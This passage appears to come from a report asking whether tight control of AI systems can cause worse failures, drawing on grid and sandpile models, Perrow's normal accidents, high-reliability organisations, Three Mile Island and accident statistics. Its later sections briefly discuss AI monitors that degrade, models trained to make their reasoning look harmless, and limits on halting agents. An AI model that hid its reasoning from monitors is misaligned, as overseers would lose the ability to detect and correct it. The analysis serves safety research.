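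Firefighting may also work as intended. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues, 2013) used the same kind of model of Catalonia and found that strong active firefighting could largely offset the extra burning expected from climate change. However, its simulations cover only a few decades, and the effects of slow fuel accumulation might take longer to appear. Evidence from real landscapes doesn't settle the question either, because long-term monitoring of how firefighting changes fire patterns remains rare (*Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity*). For now, the strong claim is credible for some conifer forests and weak for most Californian shrubland.

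### How a power grid stores up stress

In power grids, the slow build-up comes from demand. The standard model is OPA, short for ORNL-PSerc-Alaska after the American institutions that developed it. Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics*, describe how it works:

1. Demand grows by about 2% a year and varies at random from day to day. The operator adds generating capacity whenever the margin over demand falls to 20%.
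2. Each day, every line has a tiny chance of failing at random. The model then works out how to send power through the lines that remain.
3. If this overloads a line, that line may fail too, and the model reroutes the power again. The cascade ends when no more lines fail.
4. If the grid can no longer meet all demand, it cuts off some of the load. A cut of more than one part in 100,000 counts as a blackout.
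5. The next day, engineers repair the lines that failed or overloaded in the blackout and increase their capacity by 7%.

Rising demand brings power lines closer to their limits, and upgrades after blackouts restore spare capacity. With demand growing at 2% a year, one upgrade offsets about three and a half years of growth. Preventing small blackouts without strengthening the lines means those upgrades don't happen, so more of the grid runs close to its limits. A random failure is then more likely to overload one line after another.

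Carreras and colleagues added sudden bursts of demand at random points in a simulated grid. Larger bursts caused more blackouts, but the blackouts were smaller on average and the lines carried less load relative to their limits. They describe blackouts as a way for the system to release stress. These results don't by themselves prove that preventing small blackouts causes large ones, because adding small blackouts lowers the average size even if the number of large ones stays the same.

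*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) summarises earlier work on grid models as suggesting the stronger claim that upgrades and repairs meant to prevent the smallest blackouts may increase the risk of the largest. Whether this holds for real grids depends on how closely real engineers resemble those in the model, who strengthen a line only after it has been involved in a blackout. Real operators can also strengthen lines in response to a forecast or a near miss.

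### Why the largest failures dominate the total

A few additional large blackouts can outweigh a great many small ones because blackouts vary so widely in size. Newman, Carreras and colleagues report in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* that the sizes of real blackouts follow a power law over much of their range, meaning that the frequency of blackouts falls as a fixed power of their size. If the exponent is 3/2, as in many simple models of cascades, an event 100 times as large is 1,000 times as rare.

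Suppose that failures range in size from 1 to 1,000,000, that their frequency is proportional to *s*^(−3/2), where *s* is size, and that the damage they do is proportional to size. Failures larger than 10,000 would then make up 0.9% of all failures but do 90% of the damage. If the sizes instead followed an exponential distribution, in which very large events are far rarer, the largest 1% of failures would do only about 6% of the damage.

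With sizes like these, control that eliminated every failure smaller than 10,000 would prevent more than 99% of failures but only a tenth of the damage. If it also made the larger failures 12% more frequent, total damage would rise. But when the exponent is well above 2, smaller failures do most of the damage, unless the harm from a failure grows faster than its size.

A power law on its own doesn't show that stress has built up. *Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* describes a rival explanation called highly optimised tolerance, in which power laws arise because a system balances its yield against the cost of resources and its tolerance for risk. If AI incidents followed a power law, that would be a reason to worry about the largest ones, but it would not show that preventing small incidents makes large ones worse.

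### What happens when small cascades are avoided

The clearest case of backfire comes from the Bak–Tang–Wiesenfeld sandpile, a much simpler model than OPA. The sand stands for load on a network. At each step, one grain lands on a node. A node that receives more grains than it can hold topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. Each grain that moves has a small chance of disappearing, which is the only way sand leaves the network.

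*Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize* (Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza, 2013) describes a controller who can influence where each new grain of sand lands. Dropping it on a full node starts a cascade, and dropping it anywhere else avoids one for the moment. But over the long run, as much sand must leave the network as enters it, so the controller can change how often cascades happen but not the average number of topplings per grain.

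*Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks* (Turalska and Swami, 2020) simulates a network in which each node has four neighbours and each moving grain has a 5% chance of disappearing. A toppling node sends out four grains, so each toppling removes 0.2 grains on average, and the network needs an average of five topplings per step to lose one grain per step. Without control, 37% of the grains start a cascade. The table applies the average of five topplings per grain to 1,000 grains.

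| Policy | Cascades | Average topplings per cascade | Total topplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger cascades 99% of the time | 990 | 5 | 5,000 |
| No control | 370 | 14 | 5,000 |
| Avoid cascades 95% of the time | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

This is worse than selection, because avoiding cascades doesn't reduce the total. It also supports the strong claim. Noël and colleagues found that very large cascades became more common when the controller cut the frequency of cascades to 5%, and Turalska and Swami found that cascades could then reach the size of the whole network.

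Whether the controller should avoid cascades depends on how damage grows with their size. If damage is proportional to the number of topplings, total damage is the same under every policy, and anyone who values quiet days should avoid cascades as far as possible. Noël and colleagues assume that damage grows faster than size, for example as size to the power 1.5, and the best policy then often lies between the extremes. Turalska and Swami chose their cost function so that the uncontrolled frequency would be best, so their results are not independent evidence for leaving a system alone.

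*Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks* (2013) describes a scheme that makes large avalanches less likely by reducing the concentration of load in the network. According to the paper, removing only part of a node's load might avoid the small avalanches that the scheme sets off, but it might also let more load build up for a larger one.

Links between networks can also relieve load. Brummitt and colleagues ran the sandpile model on two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the proportion of nodes with a link to the other network. Raising it from about 0.1% to 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a network by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed some of the load. Each added link also made small cascades more common. An operator who cut all the links to minimise small failures would therefore have more of the largest failures.

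Adding links helped only up to about 7.5%. Beyond that, large cascades became more common again, because load crossed between the networks more easily and the links increased how much load the system could hold. The largest cascades across the two networks combined also grew with the number of links, though only slightly. Links that protect one network can therefore add to the risk for the pair. Turalska and Swami found a similar conflict. A network whose operator avoids cascades does best beside one whose operator lets small ones happen often, but only the first network benefits.

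### Control that does not backfire

Carreras and colleagues then tested a form of control that cut blackouts without making the largest ones more likely. They gave the simulated grid smart devices, such as boilers and washing machines, that can delay a task. When total demand is high, a device that would have caused a burst waits. Once demand has fallen below a lower threshold, the waiting devices start at random times so they don't all switch on together.

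For bursts up to a certain size, this kept blackouts about as frequent as on a grid without bursts. Blackouts with only one or two overloaded lines disappeared. Average blackout size rose slightly because medium-sized blackouts became more common, but the largest did not. The weak claim was therefore true of this grid, but the strong claim was not.

The paper attributes this to the devices moving demand to hours when the grid has capacity to spare. Other controls that the researchers had tried in OPA couldn't do this because they worked day by day, and they left a long tail of large blackouts. So whether control backfired depended on the kind of control, even within one model.

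With larger bursts, control still reduced the number of blackouts, but not to the level of a grid without bursts, and the distribution of blackout sizes was almost the same with control as without. The researchers tested only one artificial grid, with 400 nodes.

Postponing tasks can also make large fluctuations more likely. In an earlier design, each device measured the grid's frequency (the rate at which its current alternates, which drops when demand exceeds supply) and delayed its own task without coordinating with the others. This reduced small and medium fluctuations, but the delayed tasks piled up and then came due together, causing large ones. The backlog was like the buildup of fuel in a forest, except that the control itself had created the tasks' delay. The problem almost disappeared when devices communicated and coordinated with one another.

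### What could build up in an AI system

In the models where control backfires, stress keeps building up and small failures are the main way of releasing it. A fire burns fuel, a cascade removes sand, and a blackout prompts engineers to strengthen the lines. The effect weakens or disappears when stress can also move to a neighbouring network or ease during the quiet hours of the night. These simulations show that preventing small failures can cause larger ones, but they don't show that this happens in AI systems. For it to happen there, something in or around an AI system would have to build up when control prevents a small failure and shrink when control allows one.

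A model's weights normally stay the same while people use the model, so a blocked attempt leaves nothing in them that could build up toward a larger failure. Unlike cutting the links between two sandpiles, cutting a model off from the internet doesn't trap a surplus inside it. Further training does change the weights, but finding out whether this makes severe failures more likely would take experiments on models, not simulations of fires and grids.

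Something like fuel is more likely to build up around a model than inside it, since an agent's unreviewed access rights and the amount of work people give it can both grow for years. It is less clear that small failures reduce either one. A fire burns fuel even if nobody learns from it, but an agent that deletes the wrong file keeps all its access rights unless somebody removes them.

OPA is the closest parallel because its relief also comes from people's response to a failure. Its engineers strengthen a line only after a blackout, but AI developers could get the same relief without a failure if they treated blocked attempts as warnings.

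## The dispute over tight coupling and high-reliability organisations

Near misses and blocked attempts are useful only if somebody acts on them. Since the 1980s, sociologists have argued over whether organisations that run dangerous machinery can do this well enough to avoid disaster. One camp holds that major accidents are unavoidable in some systems and that extra safeguards can add to the danger. If that is right, tight control could cause severe failures even where nothing like fuel builds up. The other camp has studied organisations that do dangerous work for years with few serious accidents.

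### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are too complex for added warnings and safeguards to make them safe, and that each precaution adds to the complexity.

Interactive complexity means that faults can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one process to warm another, so trouble in one can affect the other. An assembly line is a linear system, because a fault halfway along will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Tight coupling means that a system has little slack and little time to correct problems. A reactor is tightly coupled because its operators cannot put off dealing with a problem, while a university is loosely coupled because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision a month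 later.

Perrow's later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, lists the signs of complexity and tight coupling. Complex systems have feedback loops, controls that interact, components that several others depend on, and operators who get information indirectly and only partly understand the process. In tightly coupled systems, the steps must follow a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers thought to include. Perrow placed whole industries on a grid according to these properties.

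| Coupling | Interactions | Examples | Where decisions belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | Linear | Dams, rail transport | At the centre |
| Tight | Complex | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft | Both at the centre and locally |
| Loose | Linear | Assembly lines, post offices | Either |
| Loose | Complex | Universities, research firms | Locally |

Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have what Perrow called a system accident, in which several small failures interact and get past the safeguards. These accidents are "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are very rare. He distinguished them from the far more common component failure accidents, in which something breaks in a way people could have foreseen and prevented. He thought society should abandon, shrink or redesign any system in which a system accident could kill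 hundreds of people at once.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Water in the plant's primary circuit carried heat out of the reactor core and passed it to a secondary circuit, which made steam for the turbine. *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's book for a university course, describes four failures within the first thirteen seconds:

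1. The pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of leaked water had set off a false signal.
2. Emergency pumps started, but their water could not get through, because maintenance staff had closed two valves two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.
3. The reactor shut down automatically but went on producing heat, as reactors do for days. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the primary circuit and then stuck open.
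4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. It actually showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

About 120,000 litres of coolant, a third of the supply, escaped through the valve over 140 minutes. As the pressure fell, steam bubbles formed around the fuel and carried heat away poorly. Other emergency pumps began to flood the core with the cold water it needed. But the instruments suggested that the pressuriser, a tank that cushions the pipes against shocks, was about to fill up. The operators had learned to prevent this because a full tank can leave the pipes liable to burst, so they cut back the flow of water to the core.

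According to Perrow, the operators could easily have handled any of the four failures on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. More than half the core melted. The rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

The accident supports part of Perrow's view of safeguards, because a precaution against burst pipes helped cause a meltdown. But other safeguards limited the harm. The containment building held, and without it the same errors could have released a disastrous amount of radioactive material. So the accident shows that a particular safety rule can make a failure worse, but not that the plant would have been safer with less control overall.

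### Central control and local judgement

Perrow saw no good way to manage a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system, but operators also need local discretion in a complex system, because only those closest to the equipment can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults. He doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once, and found that risky systems usually erred towards centralisation, which managers tend to prefer.

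This is a specific reason to worry about strict control, because central rules may prevent the routine failures that rule-makers foresaw but leave operators unable to handle an unusual one. Redesign can ease the conflict, but it usually has drawbacks. Perrow notes that Canadian reactors reportedly tolerate more mistakes than American ones but are far less efficient.

### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

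Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley thought some organisations had already solved this problem. With colleagues, they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and nuclear power plants, and called the successful ones high-reliability organisations.

Their most striking case is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft taking off and landing at short intervals among fuel and live bombs, with a young crew that changes almost completely about every forty months. The ship has a steep formal military hierarchy, but during flight operations even the most junior sailor on deck who sees a serious danger must halt everything without asking a superior. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong.

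The crew also check one another constantly. Before each landing, separate teams adjust the four engines that control the stopping cables to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a mistake. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

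High-reliability organisations deliberately keep some slack. Units normally work below capacity so that each can take over from another, and many officers know several jobs besides their own. Air traffic controllers similarly keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake.

Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld later condensed the research into five practices. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises them for AI researchers. High-reliability organisations study every small failure and near miss, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They seek several explanations for anything odd, keep a few people closely informed about what the system is doing, and practise improvising. They also let whoever has the relevant expertise make decisions, regardless of rank.

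Strict procedures are only part of what makes these organisations reliable. Carrier crews follow detailed manuals, which Rochlin and colleagues call "the book of historical errors", but nobody could run the ship from the manuals alone. Crews learn the work at sea, through constant practice. When the Navy shortened one carrier's training period by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Rochlin and colleagues even credit high staff turnover with keeping everyone teaching or learning and preventing the complacency that comes with routine.

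The example of aircraft carriers does not support looser control either, because their crews learn from near misses, exercises and other people's accidents without allowing crashes in order to learn from them. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists simulations and imagined failures among the recommended sources of learning.

The good habits can disappear quickly. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes how an American submarine, the *Greeneville*, hit a Japanese fishing boat partly because neither the sonar operator nor a control technician questioned the captain, though their jobs required it. By this account, the crew went from high to low reliability within hours. Success in one part of an organisation also may not extend to the rest. *Organizing for Reliability* acknowledges that the original research covered only particular units, such as flight operations,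 which were not necessarily typical of the whole ship.

### Nuclear near misses and the trouble with redundancy

The political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to test both theories against accidents and close calls in the American nuclear-weapons system. This is a hard test for Perrow's theory, since the armed forces had discipline, money and strong reasons to prevent an accidental nuclear war.

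*The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) describes the crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Bombers flew there to watch over an early-warning radar station, so that commanders could tell an attack from a breakdown in communications. A bomber that crashed into the station could have silenced it, and commanders would have taken that silence for an attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. In Perrow's summary of the findings, rivalries between groups and the pressure to keep operating often took priority over safety. Training was ineffective, and people often failed to learn from accidents or drew lessons that made matters worse. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, also applies the theory to nuclear alert and launch systems, and disputes the assumption that nobody has come close to using nuclear weapons since 1945.

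The evidence is less one-sided than this suggests. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, some of the safety systems worked and prevented nuclear explosions. The United States also stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash, although others stayed ready on runways. A near miss doesn't by itself show how close it came to disaster, and Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that the near misses Sagan describes can be read as evidence of either luck or strong defences.

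Sagan's later paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways that adding security guards might make a nuclear site less secure. A new guard may introduce a fault that defeats all the other guards at once (common-mode error), guards may leave the work to one another (social shirking), and managers who feel protected may take greater risks (overcompensation).

A hypothetical example shows how much common-mode error could reduce the benefit of adding guards. Suppose each guard independently has a one-in-ten chance of missing an intruder and a one-in-a-thousand chance of secretly helping the intruder past everyone else. With *n* guards, the chance of a successful theft is roughly 0.1^*n* + 0.001*n*. It falls from 10.1% with one guard to 1.2% with two and 0.40% with three, then rises slightly to 0.41% with four and keeps rising with each additional guard. Yet with ten guards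 the risk is only 1%, about a tenth of the risk with one. In this example, the strong claim holds for adding a fourth guard, but not for guarding as a whole.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that planners should not treat guards like duplicate machine parts, because guards affect one another's performance. He adds that the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a critical safety task.

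### Reliability without safety

Leveson and colleagues, who approach accidents as engineers, think that both camps confuse reliability with safety. Reliability means that a component does what its specification requires, while safety means that the system avoids unacceptable losses. Reliable components don't guarantee a safe system, because accidents can happen even when every component works.

Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal and expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and switched off the engines too early. No part had failed. The designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact, and a second copy of each would have made no difference.

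In their view, the same confusion misled people about redundancy. Duplicate parts protect against random breakdowns but not against design mistakes, and they can encourage risk-taking. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, managers took comfort from a backup seal in the booster rocket. The main seal then failed and caused the backup to fail too. More effective measures often simplify a system, for instance by removing a hazardous material or separating parts that need not affect each other.

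Leveson and colleagues also argue that the high-reliability cases were easier than they looked. Air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. Carriers in peacetime can delay landings in bad weather. The organisations had stable technology that they understood almost completely, and the researchers chose them for their good records, so their practices may not explain their success.

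The sailor's authority is also narrow, since junior crew may stop a landing but may not order one. Stopping is nearly always safe on an open sea, but at busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Letting people on the spot decide works best when the system has a safe state to return to and they don't need to know what is happening elsewhere.

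### Whether Perrow's theory can be wrong

Leveson and colleagues point out that accident rates do not match Perrow's grid. Perrow puts aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous quarter, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has exploded by accident. He puts manufacturing in the safest quarter, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

Part of this objection does not apply to Perrow's theory. He lists chemical plants separately from most manufacturing, as complex and tightly coupled. His prediction also concerns only system accidents, and he accepts that linear industries have plenty of ordinary ones. But limiting the prediction to system accidents makes the theory harder to test. Somebody has to decide after each accident whether the interaction between failures was unforeseeable, and a system that has never had a system accident may not have had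 one yet.

Perrow also admitted that he may have inferred how complex or tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents, and he saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" in the original scheme. He proposed testing the scheme on new systems with stricter definitions. Leveson and colleagues would go further and classify particular designs instead of whole industries, since two nuclear plants can differ greatly in how tightly their parts depend on each other.

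Their own approach treats safety as a problem of control, in a much broader sense than restricting an AI system. It involves working out which conditions must always hold, who or what enforces them, and whether those in charge get accurate information back. On this view, accidents come from missing or ineffective control, and safeguards may weaken over the years until a small deviation can cause a catastrophe. Commercial and political pressure can drive that decline. In the team's model of NASA's plans to return to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2% but seriously harmed the safety of the design.

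### Operators who lose their skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they think machines will do it better, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest task, and automation that works well deprives people of the practice they need for it.

Physical skills fade without use, and so does the detailed knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

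Automatic control can also hide a growing fault. If a pipe slowly blocks, a controller may open a valve further to keep the flow steady, so the operator sees normal readings until the valve is fully open. Concealment and accumulation occur together here without any deception.

Bainbridge recommended regular manual work or simulator practice, rather than letting more things go wrong. She concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators seldom have to step in. However, operators cannot use a simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has imagined. Her argument implies that people will handle the remaining emergencies worse than they once did, but whether severe accidents become more frequent depends on how many emergencies the automation prevents.

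### How AI researchers use these theories

Dietterich draws three lessons for AI from the high-reliability research. First, people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organisation, in which the AI monitors for anomalies and near misses and sends problems to the right person. Second, nobody should use AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. Third, AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence or inattention and have the power to halt operations.

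He illustrates the second lesson with face recognition. At fifteen public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of the alarms were wrong. Staff with time to check each alarm could still use such a system safely, but an officer with a body camera in an armed confrontation could not, even with identical software, because the system would be more tightly coupled. The third lesson is more doubtful, because it adds another automated safeguard that people might come to depend on.

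Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, argue that giving AI a larger role makes a system harder to understand and system accidents more likely. But they also describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two camps by considering how organisations change. An organisation may begin with sound procedures and skilled staff. As its good record continues, people grow complacent and take shortcuts, so daily practice drifts from the written rules. When an emergency then demands close coordination, they can no longer provide it.

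Such drift could also build up around an AI system. A small failure can reverse it by reminding people why the rules exist, but so can an inspection or an exercise.

Williams and Yampolskiy also give a technical example involving controllers that adjust themselves to the machine they run. While the machine runs smoothly, its signals carry too little information for the controller to estimate the machine's properties correctly. The estimates drift until the machine starts to oscillate, which supplies the missing information and lets the controller recover. In this case, the period of smooth running does cause the next failure. A monitor that developers keep retraining on recent misconduct might deteriorate in a similar way once misconduct becomes rare, though they could prevent this by keeping old examples in the training material.

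Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply Leveson's criticism to current AI safety work. They argue that tests of a model's alignment or its resistance to attack measure only one component, whereas safety depends on the whole arrangement of software, people and incentives. One widely used medical model predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money goes to the care of Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that predicting costs hid it.

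Kroll and colleagues also doubt that disasters usually come from unforeseeable interactions. In the cases they review, people typically knew of the hazard beforehand but failed to act because of rushed schedules, poor communication or commercial pressure. If AI disasters follow this pattern, the remedy is to enforce controls better rather than loosen them.

The comparison with industry fails in one respect, because training can teach a model to produce reasoning that looks harmless, while a relief valve does not learn to make its indicator light look right. Sagan's disloyal guard is a closer parallel to such a model than anything at Three Mile Island. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of risk "from AI" itself, so they give little help with this problem.

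### Where AI is tightly coupled

AI development is plainly complex by Perrow's criteria. Researchers understand models only partly and learn about them indirectly, through tests and the models' written reasoning. Models also now help to train and monitor other models. The degree of coupling varies much more.

Training a model is fairly loosely coupled, because developers can pause it and return to a saved version. An agent at work is much more tightly coupled than a chatbot, because it can act before anyone steps in. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which is quick for a human team but a long time for software that acts in seconds. Releasing an update to every customer at once also removes the slack that a gradual release preserves, as the security company CrowdStrike found with a faulty update in 2024.

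Control measures can make a system accident more or less likely. Containment separates parts of a system, as air traffic control separates sectors, and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions adds delay. Both make a system accident less likely. A monitor adds a component that can fail or mislead, like the light at Three Mile Island that showed the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a misleading explanation from an AI system can be harder to deal with than a bare alarm. Suppression gives people no more time to respond once an accident begins.

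The authority to halt an AI system resembles the sailor's authority to halt a landing, and has the same limits. Stopping a training run is usually safe, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records might leave them unusable unless the designers have provided a safe way to stop. Perrow's theory is therefore a reason to be wary of adding more and more safeguards that interact, but it supports controls that simplify a system or slow it down.

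AI companies can copy the practices of high-reliability organisations more easily than the conditions in which those organisations work. AI companies lack near-complete knowledge of their technology, and it changes far faster than carrier aviation, where Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in almost 75 years.

### What case studies show about frequency and severity

Case studies can establish that a mechanism exists. Three Mile Island, for example, shows that a safety rule can worsen an accident. But case studies can't show how often such rules prevent accidents, because nobody writes detailed studies of days when nothing goes wrong. Perrow himself complains that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. Research on high-reliability organisations has the reverse problem,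 because it began by studying successful organisations.

Even a perfect record is weaker evidence about rare events than it seems. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were constant and independent from year to year, sixty years without one would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance of almost 5%. In *A Perfect Record*, Rowan adds that analysts of such risks have few data, cannot think of every scenario and must rely on subjective judgement.

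The carriers' figures also leave out small failures. Rochlin and colleagues note that crews did not have to report a wrong setting if somebody corrected it in time, so no record of these errors exists. Without a count of them, nobody can tell whether the checks stopped a larger share of minor errors than of serious ones, as the weak claim requires.

The evidence on severity does not support the strong claim either. Perrow writes that the system accidents he documented in chemical plants, aircraft and ships caused deaths but were not catastrophic. He classes the most notorious disasters of the 1980s, including Chernobyl and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, as avoidable accidents in which people made large mistakes. By his figures, Bhopal killed 4,000 to 10,000 people. A test of a new safety system did contribute to Chernobyl, but these cases give no general reason to think accidents caused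 by complicated safeguards are worse than those caused by neglect.

Bhopal also shows how much severity can depend on circumstances outside the plant. After the disaster, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over twenty years that could have been as deadly. They were less deadly because the wind, the number of people nearby or some other condition was different. When it depends on luck which releases become catastrophes, a plant that prevents such releases also prevents some catastrophes.

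## Accident statistics on small and large failures

Many industries count small accidents as well as deaths, so researchers can check whether workplaces with fewer small accidents have more deaths or fewer. For most of the past century, safety managers assumed that these workplaces also had fewer deaths. If the strong claim is right, they should have more, at least where tight control prevents the small accidents.

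### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurance company Travelers, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original data are not available. Sources also disagree on how many cases he used. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) gives about 50,000, and *Examining the foundation*, in Safety+Health, gives 75,000.

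Managers inferred that preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. This follows if the same hazard causes both and luck decides how bad each accident is. For example, cleaning an oily floor prevents both bruises and broken legs from falls. But it does little to reduce deaths if most deaths come from explosions.

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 by checking whether a mine's less serious accidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. The table gives the odds ratio for each kind of event, which is the factor by which the odds of a fatal accident change with each additional event. The last column adjusts for hours worked and for the other kinds of event.

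| Additional event in the previous year | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Mines with more small accidents also had more fatal ones. Much of this is due to size, since mines with more workers have more accidents of every kind, but size doesn't explain all of it. Mines that later had a fatal accident had averaged 3.62 injuries that caused lost or restricted workdays per 200,000 hours worked (about a year's work for 100 people), compared with 1.70 at other mines.

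Yorio and Moore conclude that mines able to reduce lesser accidents can reduce deaths, but their data don't establish this. Their sample mixes coal mines with sand and gravel pits, and their adjusted model doesn't include mine type. About three-quarters of the events without injury were falls of rock from a roof or working face, a hazard mainly of underground mining. A high count of these events may mainly indicate that a mine is underground, and underground mines could be more dangerous for other reasons.

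They also found no fixed ratio between small and large accidents. A triangle appeared when they graded severity by working days lost, but not when they used the official categories in the table.

### Different causes for small and large accidents

The causes of small and large accidents in these mines overlapped only partly. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that handling materials caused 34% of the injuries that led to lost or restricted workdays but was not among the ten leading causes of death, the smallest of which accounted for 1.3%. Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths but 10% of those injuries. Dust explosions caused 9% of deaths and were not among the ten leading causes of those injuries.

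A mine that eliminated every handling injury would therefore prevent a third of these injuries but hardly any deaths. This is another example of selection, and it supports only the weak claim.

A former safety director at General Motors noticed the same mismatch in the late 1980s. He told Safety+Health that the hazards that killed workers there had nothing to do with sprains and strains, but that senior managers believed driving minor injuries towards zero would also eliminate deaths. But a study of British railways by Wright and van der Schaaf, cited by Yorio and Moore, found consistent causes behind minor and severe events. Whether preventing small accidents helps prevent large ones therefore depends on the industry and on which small accidents people prevent.

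### Two studies that point the other way

Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998), in *Accidents and Fatal Accidents*, studied Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991. Death rates tended to be higher when non-fatal accidents were less frequent, though the relationship was statistically significant only in construction.

Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, treat a correlation of −0.82 between reported incidents and death rates (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) as evidence that the building sites reporting the fewest incidents had the highest death rates. But the correlation comes from Saloniemi and Oksanen, who studied whole industries over time, and a pattern across years doesn't show which sites were most dangerous.

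The state of the economy may explain some of the pattern. The death rate in construction also rose as the volume of building fell. A slump could change both the kind of work that continues and workers' willingness to report minor injuries. Saloniemi and Oksanen think that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes, and they warn that the number of non-fatal accidents depends partly on how people compile the statistics.

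The inverse relationship does not appear in Finland's national totals. In Statistics Finland's yearly counts for all industries over the same fifteen years, the correlation between accidents and deaths at work is about −0.03. Leaving out 1991, when accidents fell by 16% and deaths rose from 106 to 124, changes it to +0.23. These are totals rather than rates, so they don't contradict the result for construction. But with only about a hundred deaths a year in the whole country, a single year can change such a correlation a lot.

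*Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared each major American jet airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996 with a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to be slightly safer for passengers.

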